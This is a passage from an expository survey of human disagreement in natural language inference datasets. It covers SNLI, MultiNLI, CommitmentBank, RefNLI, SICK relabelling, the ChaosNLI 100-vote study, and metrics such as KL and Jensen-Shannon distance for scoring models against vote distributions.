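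Most of the training pairs have only one label, so the data can't show whether people disagree about them. In SNLI, all 20,000 development and test pairs were validated and have five labels, but only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs were. The other 513,000 or so have only their author's label. If they resemble the validated pairs, more than 200,000 of them would have drawn at least one dissenting vote, and a panel would not have confirmed the author's label for about 45,000. In MultiNLI, none of the 392,702 training pairs has a second label.

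The 89.0 percent rate at which individual annotators matched the gold label is also slightly inflated, because each person's vote helped to choose that label. It is still a useful comparison for model scores. Williams and colleagues report that ESIM, one of the best models of the time, reached 86.7 percent on SNLI, about two points lower. Bowman and Dahl's worry about models that gain by predicting the majority vote applies near that level.

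### SuperGLUE and the 80 percent threshold

Some later benchmarks went back to removing disputed items. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) is a set of eight language tasks with a public leaderboard, meant to replace an earlier set on which models had overtaken non-expert humans. One of its two entailment tasks merges data from four RTE challenges, including RTE-1 and RTE-3, whose organisers had already discarded disputed pairs. The other comes from CommitmentBank, a corpus of short texts that contain one clause inside another, such as "he didn't know" in "might have meant he didn't know". Annotators rated how certain the writer was that the inner clause was true, from +3 (certainly true) to −3 (certainly false).

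Wang and colleagues kept only items with agreement above 80 percent, which left 557 of the corpus's 1,200 items. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021), a thesis that restores the removed items, explains how an earlier study of the same corpus applied the 80 percent rule. That study counted positive scores as entailment, zero as neutral and negative scores as contradiction, and kept an item if at least 80 percent of its scores fell into one of these groups.

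Annotators disagreed sharply on some of the excluded items. In one, a character reflects that if she had said Carolyn had borrowed a book from Clare, "they" would have given her the address. Eight annotators rated whether Carolyn had borrowed the book. Four leaned towards yes, three were certain that she had not, and only one chose zero, the neutral score. The average is 0.25, which is close to neutral.

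Other excluded items are much less controversial. When a character shook his head in a way that "might have meant he didn't know", six of eight annotators (75 percent) gave zero for whether he knew, so the item failed. The thesis uses a looser rule that also depends on how far apart the scores are. This rule moves 59 such items back under a standard label and leaves 585 as real disagreements.

Those 585 are not a random sample of the corpus. The thesis tests seven simple grammatical rules, one of which predicts disagreement whenever the inner clause is part of an "if" condition. On a test set that includes the disputed items under a fourth label, "disagreement", the rules reach 54.2 percent accuracy, compared with 45.4 percent for always answering "disagreement". The best trained model reaches 65.6 percent. Grammar therefore predicts some of the disagreement, and a filter based on agreement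 removes some constructions more often than others. A high score on SuperGLUE's version is weaker evidence of how well a model handles conditionals than the size of the original corpus might suggest.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that dropping the "-" pairs damages the neutral label. They distinguish "true neutral" pairs, which annotators label neutral because they find no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, from "conflicting neutral" pairs, which get the label because there are strong reasons for both.

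Nighojkar and colleagues illustrate a conflict with an SNLI pair about two people embracing. In an ordinary hug the two face opposite ways, but if one hugs the other from behind, they face the same way. The annotators split, and the pair got a "-". Nighojkar and colleagues think it should count as a form of neutral. If such pairs are removed, a model can score well on neutral without being tested on cases where the evidence points both ways.

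The arithmetic of the "-" rule supports part of this argument. Every pair it removes has votes for both entailment and contradiction, so each is a good candidate for a conflict. But these pairs make up only 2 percent of the validated data, so restoring them would change overall accuracy very little. The larger problem may be in the pairs the rule keeps. Nighojkar and colleagues report that neutral is the most common label when agreement is below 80 percent and the least common when agreement is perfect.

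They also trained five language models to sort SNLI and MultiNLI pairs into four classes, using several schemes. One scheme put all low-agreement pairs into a class called "disagreement". Each of the others split one standard label into a high-agreement and a low-agreement version. The models always had the lowest F1 with the "disagreement" class. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right with the share of the class's members it finds.

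Nighojkar and colleagues take this as evidence for dividing neutral in two. The result supports that less strongly than they suggest, because dividing entailment or contradiction also beat the "disagreement" class, and a class that models learn easily may still describe meaning poorly. They also had to identify conflicts from vote counts, because no dataset they knew of recorded why annotators chose neutral. A pair with three votes for neutral and two for entailment would therefore count as low-agreement neutral even though nobody saw a contradiction. The cat pair fits neither of their types, because one of its readings is neutral and the other is a contradiction.

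Their objection to averaging is more convincing. UNLI, a dataset based on SNLI, replaces the three labels with a slider from impossible to very likely and includes only the mean rating for each pair. A score near 0.5 can mean that everyone was unsure or that people chose opposite ends of the slider. The averages can also be puzzling. For a premise about a woman sitting on a ledge and the hypothesis "A man sits on a ledge", four of five SNLI annotators chose contradiction, but the UNLI score is 0.88, close to very likely.

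### When the sentences do not share an event

Fact-checking systems often use NLI models to compare a claim with text retrieved by a search. The claim and the text may be about different people or events, a situation that SNLI's design excludes. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefNLI, a benchmark for measuring the effect of this mismatch.

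Chen and colleagues took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each. An existing RoBERTa model, trained on several NLI datasets, then compared each claim with each sentence in its passages. After excluding sentences from the page known to contain the evidence, they sampled pairs that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction and judged 1,143 of them by hand. Three of the researchers labelled a subset separately, agreeing with a kappa of 0.83.

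Besides the usual three labels, they used "ambiguous" for pairs whose label depends on what a word refers to. In one pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001, and the retrieved sentence gives 2009 as the year "he" debuted. The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant otherwise. A pair counts as neutral only if the sentence is irrelevant to the claim whatever its words refer to. For example, a sentence about rare-earth deposits doesn't show whether Wales has coal, wherever the deposits are.

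Of the 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. RoBERTa had labeled all of them as entailments or contradictions, so at most 9 percent of its labels were correct.

Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large on five NLI datasets, separately and in combination, and compared it with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose Google model that was given eight worked examples. A model's precision on a label is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. Its recall is the share of pairs with that label that it labels correctly.

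| Model | Contradiction: precision | Contradiction: recall | Entailment: precision | Entailment: recall | Neutral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI | 8.4% | 93.9% | 50.8% | 89.2% | 22.0% |
| T5, trained on MultiNLI | 10.9% | 93.9% | 62.8% | 86.5% | 42.2% |
| T5, trained on all five | 15.8% | 92.4% | 25.8% | 89.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8% | 59.1% | 56.6% | 81.1% | 90.5% |

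The SNLI-trained model found 62 of the 66 contradictions, but it predicted contradiction about 738 times. A fact-checker built on it would often label a claim false because an unrelated page described something else. Gemini made far fewer such mistakes, though most of the contradictions it predicted were still wrong. This version of Gemini dates from 2023, several generations ago, so current models may do better.

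These rates overstate the errors to expect on ordinary search results, because an NLI model had already labelled every pair in RefNLI as entailment or contradiction. The published precision and recall figures add up to 1,008 pairs, which is the total without the ambiguous ones. RefNLI therefore appears to give models no credit for recognising unclear reference, even though that is its subject. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect NLI models to work well on ambiguous pairs.

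To test whether the training data caused the errors, Chen and colleagues removed entailment and contradiction examples whose two sentences shared few words, which they thought depended most on the same-event assumption. They also rebalanced the labels. Recall on neutral pairs rose from 53.9 to 69.1 percent, and precision on contradictions from 15.8 to 20.3 percent. Both scores improved, as they predicted, but about four out of five predicted contradictions were still wrong. Either word overlap is a crude way to find the affected examples, or the assumption is only part of the cause.

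Some human disagreement may also arise because it is unclear whether the two sentences refer to the same event. Chen and colleagues examined 500 SNLI and 500 MultiNLI pairs from the set with a hundred labels per pair. The annotators for that set were not explicitly told to assume a shared event. Chen and colleagues judged the reference ambiguous in 47 percent of the SNLI pairs and 46 percent of the MultiNLI pairs, and annotators were more likely to choose neutral on those pairs.

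Their main statistical evidence that ambiguity is linked to disagreement is less sound. They correlate the number of votes for two labels across pairs, and treat a correlation near −1 as agreement. But if nobody chose entailment, the neutral votes would always equal 100 minus the contradiction votes, and the correlation would be −1 even if the votes on every pair were split almost evenly. In SNLI, the correlation between contradiction and neutral votes is −0.61 for ambiguous pairs and −0.23 for the others. If a correlation closer to −1 did mean more agreement, people would agree more about the ambiguous pairs, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

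### How far better guidelines can repair the labels

Some disagreements come from poor instructions, and SICK, the caption-based corpus described earlier, shows how much fixing them can help. Its original annotators did not know that the sentences came from captions and saw only one example of each label. As a result, they labeled one pair neutral even though one sentence said a woman was carrying a bag and the other denied it, presumably because the sentences could describe two different women.

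Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, asked 12 graduate students to relabel 224 SICK pairs in both directions and explain their choices. They told the students to treat the first sentence as a photo caption and to assume both sentences described the same people and events. The students' labels differed from the originals in 17 percent of cases, but their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.64.

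The explanations showed that the new rule had not ended the confusion between neutral and contradiction. One pair describes two sumo wrestlers fighting and a man riding a water toy. Annotators chose contradiction because the people and activities were completely different, but the researchers thought the pair should be neutral. In another pair, the premise is that a girl is having a tattoo removed from her hand, and the hypothesis is that she is getting one there. Two students saw a contradiction, but the third imagined both happening at once.

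Kalouli and colleagues worked out more detailed rules for the later repair of the whole corpus. A man walking and a woman walking contradict each other, because the rules treat them as the same person. Walking and dancing are neutral, because someone can do both, while fasting and eating are a contradiction. If a word has two senses, annotators should choose the one that makes the sentences match. For example, if one sentence has a person folding a sheet and the other has a person folding a piece of paper, they should take "sheet" to mean paper.

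Rules like these produce consistent labels, but they also changed many of the old ones. Of the 3,138 pairs the team annotated by hand, 1,176 lost their original label under strict logic, including 699 that went from neutral to contradiction, as one would expect from a same-event rule. RoBERTa, trained on the original labels, scored 90.5 percent on the original test set and 83.9 percent with the strictly logical labels. Training on the new labels raised the second score to 87.9 percent.

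But the rule about "sheet" chooses one reading for everyone, and Kalouli and colleagues were not satisfied with it. Their final scheme allows a strict label and a common-sense label, and 307 of the hand-annotated pairs needed two different labels. The team also sorted 345 practice pairs by type of problem. Of the 31 pairs with an ambiguous word or sentence, 30 needed two labels, compared with none of the 254 pairs without a special problem. Better guidelines removed much of the inconsistency in SICK, but a single label failed most often on ambiguous sentences.

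Nighojkar and colleagues object that the scheme never defines "strict", so annotators must decide what counts as strictly logical instead of what counts as neutral. The kappa for the strict labels on the hand-annotated pairs was 0.635, which suggests that experts still found the decision difficult.

The same-event rule also limits where the repaired labels apply. It makes sense for two captions of one photo, but a model trained on those 699 new contradictions would probably learn to treat sentences about different events as if they described the same one, which led to false contradictions in RefNLI.

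## Fifty judgments per pair: is disagreement noise?

Five votes are too few to show whether a split would recur with other people, so in 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 judgments for each of 500 pairs. If disagreement is noise, the judgments on a pair should scatter around one true answer, and an average or a majority vote should recover it. If the same split recurs among new annotators, a single label misrepresents how people understand the pair.

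### A slider instead of three labels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, the second RTE challenge (RTE-2), JOCI and DNC. JOCI tests common-sense inferences, and DNC tests particular features of language, mostly with hypotheses generated from templates. This variety made it less likely that one dataset's quirks would explain the results. No sentence had more than 20 words.

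Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, rated each pair by moving a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The slider ran from −50 to 50, but the workers saw no numbers. The short instructions gave three examples, all with a premise about a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. The slider should go far to the right for "The woman is outside", far to the left for "The woman is in her living room", and in the centre for "The woman has brown hair".

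UNLI, a dataset of slider ratings for SNLI pairs, includes only averages, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept every rating. They could therefore tell whether annotators shared the same uncertainty, which produces one cluster of middling ratings, or disagreed, which produces two separate clusters.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 of the 509 workers because their ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and another 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Removing people who often disagree with others is more likely to hide real disagreement than to create it.

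People also use sliders differently. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, plotted individual workers' ratings of the same 20 pairs from this dataset, and the spreads varied widely. To correct for such habits, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a rating, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that worker's ratings in the batch. The ratings of a worker who stays between −20 and 20 then become comparable with those of a worker who uses the whole slider.

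### One bell curve or several

Grove and White, in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge in gradient inference*, give an example of how an average can mislead. A hundred people hear "My uncle is running the race" and rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the uncle is to have good managerial skills. People who take him for a runner might answer about 2, and people who take him for the organiser about 8. If the two groups are equal in size, the average is 5, even though nobody answered 5.

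Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test looks for this pattern. They modelled noise around one true answer as a single bell curve (a normal distribution). The curve can be wider for a harder pair, but it still has one centre. The alternative was a mixture of several bell curves:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each N is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The weights w add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of ratings that its curve accounts for. The fitting procedure determined the number of curves, which could be one.

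Extra curves make it easier for a model to fit the ratings it is fitted to, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the models on other ratings. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings, fitted both models to the rest, and calculated how probable the ten were under each model. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

Suppose that half of the ratings centre on −1 and half on +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-fitting single curve peaks at 0, where there are almost no ratings. At +1, the mixture's density is about 2.8 times the single curve's. But if the two clusters arose by chance and a new rating fell at 0, the single curve's density there would be more than 70 times the mixture's. A mixture fitted to chance clusters therefore does badly on new ratings.

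Most pairs had one consensus answer, and the mixture offered no advantage over a single curve. For 20 percent of the pairs, or about 100, a second curve had a weight above 0.2. A third curve rarely mattered. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the new ratings better. Those ratings came from people whose answers had not been used to fit the models, so the second cluster had reappeared in a different group of raters.

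Some disagreements were about the meaning of a single word, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful, or whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true. In an SNLI pair, raters disagreed about whether two descriptions could refer to the same scene.

The 20 percent figure is a rough count of pairs with two answers. Because the slider stops at both ends, ratings can pile up near one end and trail off towards the middle. A single symmetrical curve fits that shape badly, and adding a second curve to cover the tail can improve the fit, so a pair can be counted as having two answers even when people broadly agree. The 0.2 threshold lowers the count, because it excludes any reading that fewer than one person in five adopts.

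The study undermines the coin-flip model of hard items for a minority of pairs, because using the same coin for every hard pair cannot explain why the splits differ in size or follow the meaning of a particular word. Two stable clusters alone would not refute the model, since a fair coin would also split each new group of annotators about evenly.

For most of the 496 pairs, one answer with noise around it adequately described the judgments. Later summaries can make disagreement beyond noise sound more widespread than the study found. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) credits the study with showing that disagreement "cannot be reduced to noise around a single true label".

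### Does more context settle disputes?

People might disagree about isolated sentences because each person imagines a different context. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a more general or more specific term, an opposite, or another member of the same category. Raters saw the original word and its replacement alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the hypothesis. The experiment covered about 100 pairs, according to *NLI-variation-data*, Pavlick's description of the published data.

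| What raters saw | Variance of the ratings | Mixture's advantage (log likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected context to reduce disagreement, but the variance rose at each step. Each worker's rescaled ratings have a variance of 1, so a figure of 0.56 means that roughly half the spread came from people disagreeing about the same pair.

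In one example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not involve the other. Raters who read the full paragraph, about boating on a particular canal and what people use the water for, split into a larger group near contradiction and a smaller one near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share a default meaning for single words, while a paragraph gives them more to reason from, such as what the writer is trying to say.

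The paper calls the experiment exploratory because longer texts take more effort to read. Tired or distracted raters would produce a higher variance even if they all understood the text the same way. The mixture measure partly addresses this problem, since random mistakes should widen one cluster of ratings without creating a second. The mixture's advantage roughly doubled between words and sentences, so effort alone is a poor explanation for that change. The advantage barely changed between sentences and paragraphs, so effort could account for all the extra variance there.

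The rescaling may also have exaggerated the rise in variance. When the pairs in a batch have similar answers, each worker's ratings lie close together, and rescaling spreads them out, which also magnifies any disagreement. Pairs of opposite words probably produce clearer answers at the ends of the slider than whole sentences do.

The paragraphs were also not chosen to resolve disagreements. Rewording "I'm afraid" ended the disagreement over the cat pair, but a Wikipedia paragraph may contain nothing about the disputed word. The experiment shows that adding text does not reliably resolve disagreement, though a few words chosen to clarify the disputed one still might.

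### Two readings or two groups of people

Ratings may form two clusters because the sentence has two readings, or because everyone reads it the same way but some people apply a stricter standard for what follows. The clusters alone do not show which explanation is right. If standards are the cause, the same people should give the stricter ratings across many pairs.

Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, found stable differences of this kind. They asked Dutch-speaking psychology students to judge 20 sentences such as "Some oaks are trees". The sentence is logically true, but it seems false to anyone who takes "some" to mean "not all". Of the 130 students in the analysis, 45 percent belonged to a group that almost always answered "false" and 34 percent to a group that almost always answered "true". The other 21 percent were inconsistent. If all the students had answered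 at random, each with a probability of "false" equal to the overall rate, only about one in 500 would have answered "false" at least 18 times. The experiment may have partly caused this consistency, because people who see 20 similar sentences in a row may settle on a rule for answering.

The evidence for separate readings is better for verbs such as "confess". Grove and White compared statistical models of slider ratings for 20 verbs. In one kind of model, a listener either takes the clause after the verb for granted or does not. In the other, the verb supports the clause to some degree. The either-or models fitted better in an existing dataset and in three new ones. This helps explain the two peaks for "confess that", but does not show whether the same people always choose the same reading.

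Choi tagged negation and words such as "every", "most" and "only" in 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, and found that these features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. The tags do not cover words with two senses, so that kind of ambiguity could still contribute to disagreement.

Some second clusters may come from how annotators use the slider. Gantt and colleagues trained models on two other inference datasets that recorded who gave each answer. Predictions improved when the models could shift their answers up or down for each person, but did not improve further when the models could also learn how each person judges the sentences. Gantt and colleagues conclude that annotators may differ mainly in how they use the response scale.

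Rescaling removes a constant shift in an annotator's ratings, but not every difference in how annotators use the scale. In UNLI, Nighojkar and colleagues found that many ratings of neutral pairs lay near the bottom of the scale instead of the middle. They suspect that annotators did not know where to place a hypothesis when the premise gives no information about it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used their brown-hair example to tell raters to place such pairs at the centre, which should have made this confusion rarer in their data.

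### BERT's probabilities and human judgments

An NLI model usually gives a probability for each label, and those probabilities might reflect how people's judgments divide. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best. They trained a separate copy on each dataset, leaving out the pairs they had collected ratings for. They converted the slider ratings into labels. For the three-label datasets, they counted ratings below −16.7 as contradiction, those above 16.7 as entailment, and the rest as neutral.

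This gave each pair a new majority label, which they could compare with the original gold label.

| Dataset | Original label matches new majority | BERT's accuracy on original labels | BERT's accuracy on new majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 79.0% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| MultiNLI | 70.7% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| RTE-2 | 69.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |
| DNC | 78.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| JOCI | 65.1% | 69.8% | 58.1% |

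Between a fifth and a third of the original labels did not match the new majority. Some of these mismatches may come from the cut-offs, since a rater who leans slightly towards "true" counts as neutral.

For the main comparison, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept only the 289 pairs on which the original label, the new majority label and BERT's top choice agreed, so ordinary scoring would mark BERT correct on every pair. They measured the mismatch between BERT's probabilities and the human labels with cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives little probability to labels that people often chose. It was 0.37 for the human labels and 0.03 for an equal number of labels drawn at random from BERT's own probabilities, so chance cannot explain the difference.

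BERT was overconfident on an SNLI pair with an unclear reference, where people were divided, and underconfident on an RTE-2 pair where people agreed. Its confidence varied mostly by dataset. It usually put nearly all the probability on one label for SNLI, where its accuracy was high, and spread the probability across labels for RTE-2, where it was right less than half the time.

This result is about 2019 models trained on single labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 language models disagree with one another mostly on texts that also divide people, though the task was sorting texts into categories, not NLI.

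### Scoring models against distributions

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed judging NLI models by how well they predict the full distribution of human judgments, for example by cross-entropy, instead of by accuracy on a majority label. They argued that understanding language includes knowing where people are likely to differ. An application built on the model could then decide what to do with a disputed inference.

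Such a test needs many raters per pair, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski regarded their own 496 pairs as only a start. They paid $0.30 for 20 ratings. At that rate, 50 ratings for every SNLI training pair would cost about $410,000 before fees. They found it unsatisfying to train models on full distributions of ratings, because people rarely see many others respond to the same sentence. They would prefer models that learn what causes uncertainty from many examples with one label each.

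Kalouli and colleagues object that a distribution of judgments does not show what produced it. In one of their examples, annotators judge whether someone at the beach is near the sea. A strict reader would answer neutral, because some lakes have beaches, while a reader relying on common sense would answer entailment. A model could predict how people split on such a pair without identifying whether they applied different standards or understood the sentences differently.

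## ChaosNLI: a hundred labels on the most disputed pairs

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted researchers to score models against the full spread of human judgments, but their own dataset had only 496 pairs. In 2020 Nie and colleagues released a larger one, ChaosNLI, with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Annotators chose among the usual labels instead of moving a slider, so researchers can compare the new votes directly with the old gold labels.

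The items come from three development sets, which researchers use to check models before a final test. The 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI all have a gold label that won only three of the original five votes. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of αNLI, an abductive task in which a reader sees the beginning and end of a short story and picks which of two hypotheses better explains how one led to the other.

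### A sample chosen for low agreement

The SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI are roughly the most disputed sixth of their development sets, excluding the few pairs with no gold label, so their rates of disagreement don't represent NLI data as a whole. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31 bits, about that of a 94-to-6 split between two labels. For the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, it was 0.80 bits, about that of a 76-to-24 split.

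Pairs with a four-to-one vote are missing from both groups, and some of them are probably ambiguous too, because five votes give only a rough measure of disagreement. If 60 percent of people would choose one label and 40 percent another, a panel of five splits three to two only 58 percent of the time. The other 42 percent of such pairs would have been left out because their votes were too lopsided. A pair with a 90-to-10 split still has an 8 percent chance of being included.

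The αNLI items give a better idea of an unfiltered set, though for a different task. Most drew either near-total agreement or a deep split. Nie and colleagues expected SNLI and MultiNLI to show a similar pattern if someone relabelled them in full.

### Checking workers when disagreement is the data

Researchers usually catch careless annotators by comparing their labels with everyone else's, but on disputed pairs a careless label looks the same as a minority reading. Nie and colleagues instead tested workers on pairs with an answer that nobody seriously disputes. To find these pairs, they collected 50 labels for each of a sample of training items and kept the items on which more than 95 percent of people agreed.

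New workers had to label five of these easy pairs correctly before starting, and 39.9 percent failed. Those who passed then labelled 10 to 12 more, with a correction after each mistake, and had to get at least 75 percent right. During the real work, about one item in ten was a hidden test pair. Workers whose accuracy on these fell below 75 percent, or who missed four in a row, lost access. The training and the hidden tests together removed another 14.1 percent.

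Average accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at about 92 percent. So even on a pair with one clear answer, several of the hundred votes may be mistakes, and a label with seven or eight votes is weak evidence of a second reading. The 20-vote threshold that Jiang and de Marneffe used for their label sets is well above this level. The checks could also have hidden some real disagreement, because a worker who is repeatedly told the "correct" label may start looking for the answer that most people would give.

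### How often the majority changed

With a hundred votes instead of five, many of the gold labels turned out to be minority opinions.

| Source | Items relabelled | Majority changed | Changes as a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| MultiNLI | 1,599 | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

For SNLI and MultiNLI, the last column is a minimum because it counts every pair outside ChaosNLI as unchanged. The αNLI items had only one original label each, so their rate cannot be compared with the other two.

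Chance explains some of the changes. If 60 percent of people would choose one label and 40 percent another, a panel of five will give the second label a majority 32 percent of the time. But the changes also favored one label in each sample. In the SNLI sample, neutral gained a net 136 pairs, while entailment lost 65 and contradiction lost 71. In the MultiNLI sample, entailment gained 228, while neutral lost 138 and contradiction lost 90.

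Nie and colleagues did not tell workers to assume a shared photo. This may explain part of the shift in SNLI, but not the move towards entailment in MultiNLI. They suggest that MultiNLI's mix of genres may be responsible for that move, but leave the question open.

Two SNLI pairs show why a low-agreement vote from five people is hard to interpret. In one, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The original five annotators voted three for entailment and two for neutral, and the hundred new annotators split 50 to 50. A parachute brings people down safely, but "falling to safety" can suggest an escape from danger, and this person may be gliding for fun.

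The premise of the other pair is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. This pair also had three votes for entailment and two for neutral, so the old gold label was entailment. Of the hundred new workers, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. Neutral fits because she could be listening to a podcast or to nothing. The seven entailment votes might just be mistakes, so the pair looks fairly clear and its old gold label looks wrong.

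A mistake like that can easily happen by chance. Suppose the person who wrote the hypothesis meant it as an entailment. At least two of the four checkers then had to agree with the writer. If each had a 7 percent chance of doing so, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. In a development set of 10,000 pairs, that rate could produce a fair number of wrong labels.

Collecting a hundred votes corrects the label on the headphones pair, but a majority label still misrepresents the parachute pair. Nie and colleagues list its new majority label as entailment even though the vote was a tie, so a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong under both the old label and the new one. Choi counts 28 such ties among the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. Other pairs split the vote three ways. When the premise was that tourist information offices can be very helpful and the hypothesis was that some are very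 unhelpful, 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

### Two ways to measure distance from the human votes

To score a model on the whole vote, Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave the labels with the shares of people who chose them. One of their measures is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and the sum runs over the labels. KL equals the cross-entropy that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used, minus the entropy of the human votes, so a perfect match scores 0. KL has no upper limit, because pᵢ / qᵢ grows without bound as qᵢ approaches zero.

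Their main measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q) / 2:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The Jensen-Shannon distance is always finite and is the same whichever distribution comes first. The published scores are consistent with natural logarithms, which make the largest possible distance about 0.83. Some papers also use "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which leaves out the square root and gives much smaller numbers.

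The two measures can rank models differently. Their values for the parachute pair, where the human shares are 50, 50 and 0 percent, are as follows.

| Model's probabilities (E / N / C) | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 99% / 1% / 0% | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The models in the second and third rows choose the same label, so they have the same accuracy, but the more confident one has three times the KL. Assigning equal probabilities to all three labels gives a lower KL than the 90-10 model but a higher JSD.

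### The models of 2020

Nie and colleagues trained nine models, including BERT and its improved successor RoBERTa, on SNLI and MultiNLI gold labels. They also had a second group of people label 200 random pairs from each source, collecting 100 new labels per pair. The table shows results for the largest RoBERTa model, a baseline that gives every label equal probability, and the second group of people.

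| | SNLI: JSD | SNLI: matches new majority | MultiNLI: JSD | MultiNLI: matches new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, or always the commonest label | 0.383 | 53.7% | 0.302 | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 78.7% | 0.311 | 63.5% |
| Second group of 100 people | 0.061 | 94% | 0.070 | 86% |

On the MultiNLI pairs, all nine models were further from the human votes than equal probabilities for the three labels would have been. The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were more accurate than the smaller ones but also further from the votes. None of the models had been trained to predict the spread of votes, so a poor fit is unsurprising, but a worse fit than equal probabilities means that they were often confident where people were divided.

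Sampling error alone would put a distance of about 0.06 between two random samples of 100 votes from the same population, which is close to the distance Nie and colleagues measured between their two groups of people. The two groups therefore split in nearly the same way on each pair. This is stronger evidence against the coin-flip model than Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had, because it covers the sizes of the splits as well as their existence.

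Even so, the two groups' majority labels differed on 14 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. When a vote is nearly even, a few people can change the majority label while barely changing the distribution.

### Accuracy by level of agreement

Nie and colleagues then sorted the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by entropy into five groups of equal size. In the group with the most agreement, where entropy was below about 0.66 bits, the models matched the new majority label about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy fell with each drop in agreement, to around 50 percent in the most divided group, where some models did no better than always giving the most common label.

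They conclude that models had nearly solved the pairs people agree on, and that most of the remaining errors on these benchmarks came from pairs people dispute. They question whether further gains on the disputed pairs are worth pursuing. Low accuracy on those pairs isn't necessarily a failure of understanding, since a person who fully understands both readings of the parachute pair still has to guess which one most annotators will choose.

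A model that always chose the label preferred by the hundred new workers would match the old gold labels on 75.0 percent of the ChaosNLI pairs from SNLI and 68.2 percent of those from MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large matched them on 74.9 and 67.4 percent. Scored against the old labels, as on the ordinary leaderboard, it was nearly level with a perfect predictor of majority opinion, even though it missed the new majority label on about a fifth of the SNLI pairs and more than a third of the MultiNLI pairs.

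Over the full MultiNLI development set, the imaginary model would lose about five percentage points because of outdated labels. A real model could outscore it only by reproducing the accidental results of five-person votes, so a gain of a point or two near the top of the leaderboard is little evidence of better understanding.

### Training on the votes

*Embracing Ambiguity* (Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues, 2021) built a training set called AmbiNLI from existing data to train models on label distributions. It included about 36,000 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs that had five labels each and were not in ChaosNLI. A pair with three votes for entailment and two for neutral got a target of 60 percent entailment and 40 percent neutral.

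They first trained BERT on ordinary gold labels, then continued training it on these targets. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same extra pairs with gold labels only.

| Extra training | SNLI: JSD | SNLI: accuracy | MultiNLI: JSD | MultiNLI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 75.0% | 0.335 | 55.7% |
| Gold labels | 0.231 | 75.0% | 0.302 | 56.6% |
| Vote shares | 0.189 | 75.5% | 0.262 | 58.1% |

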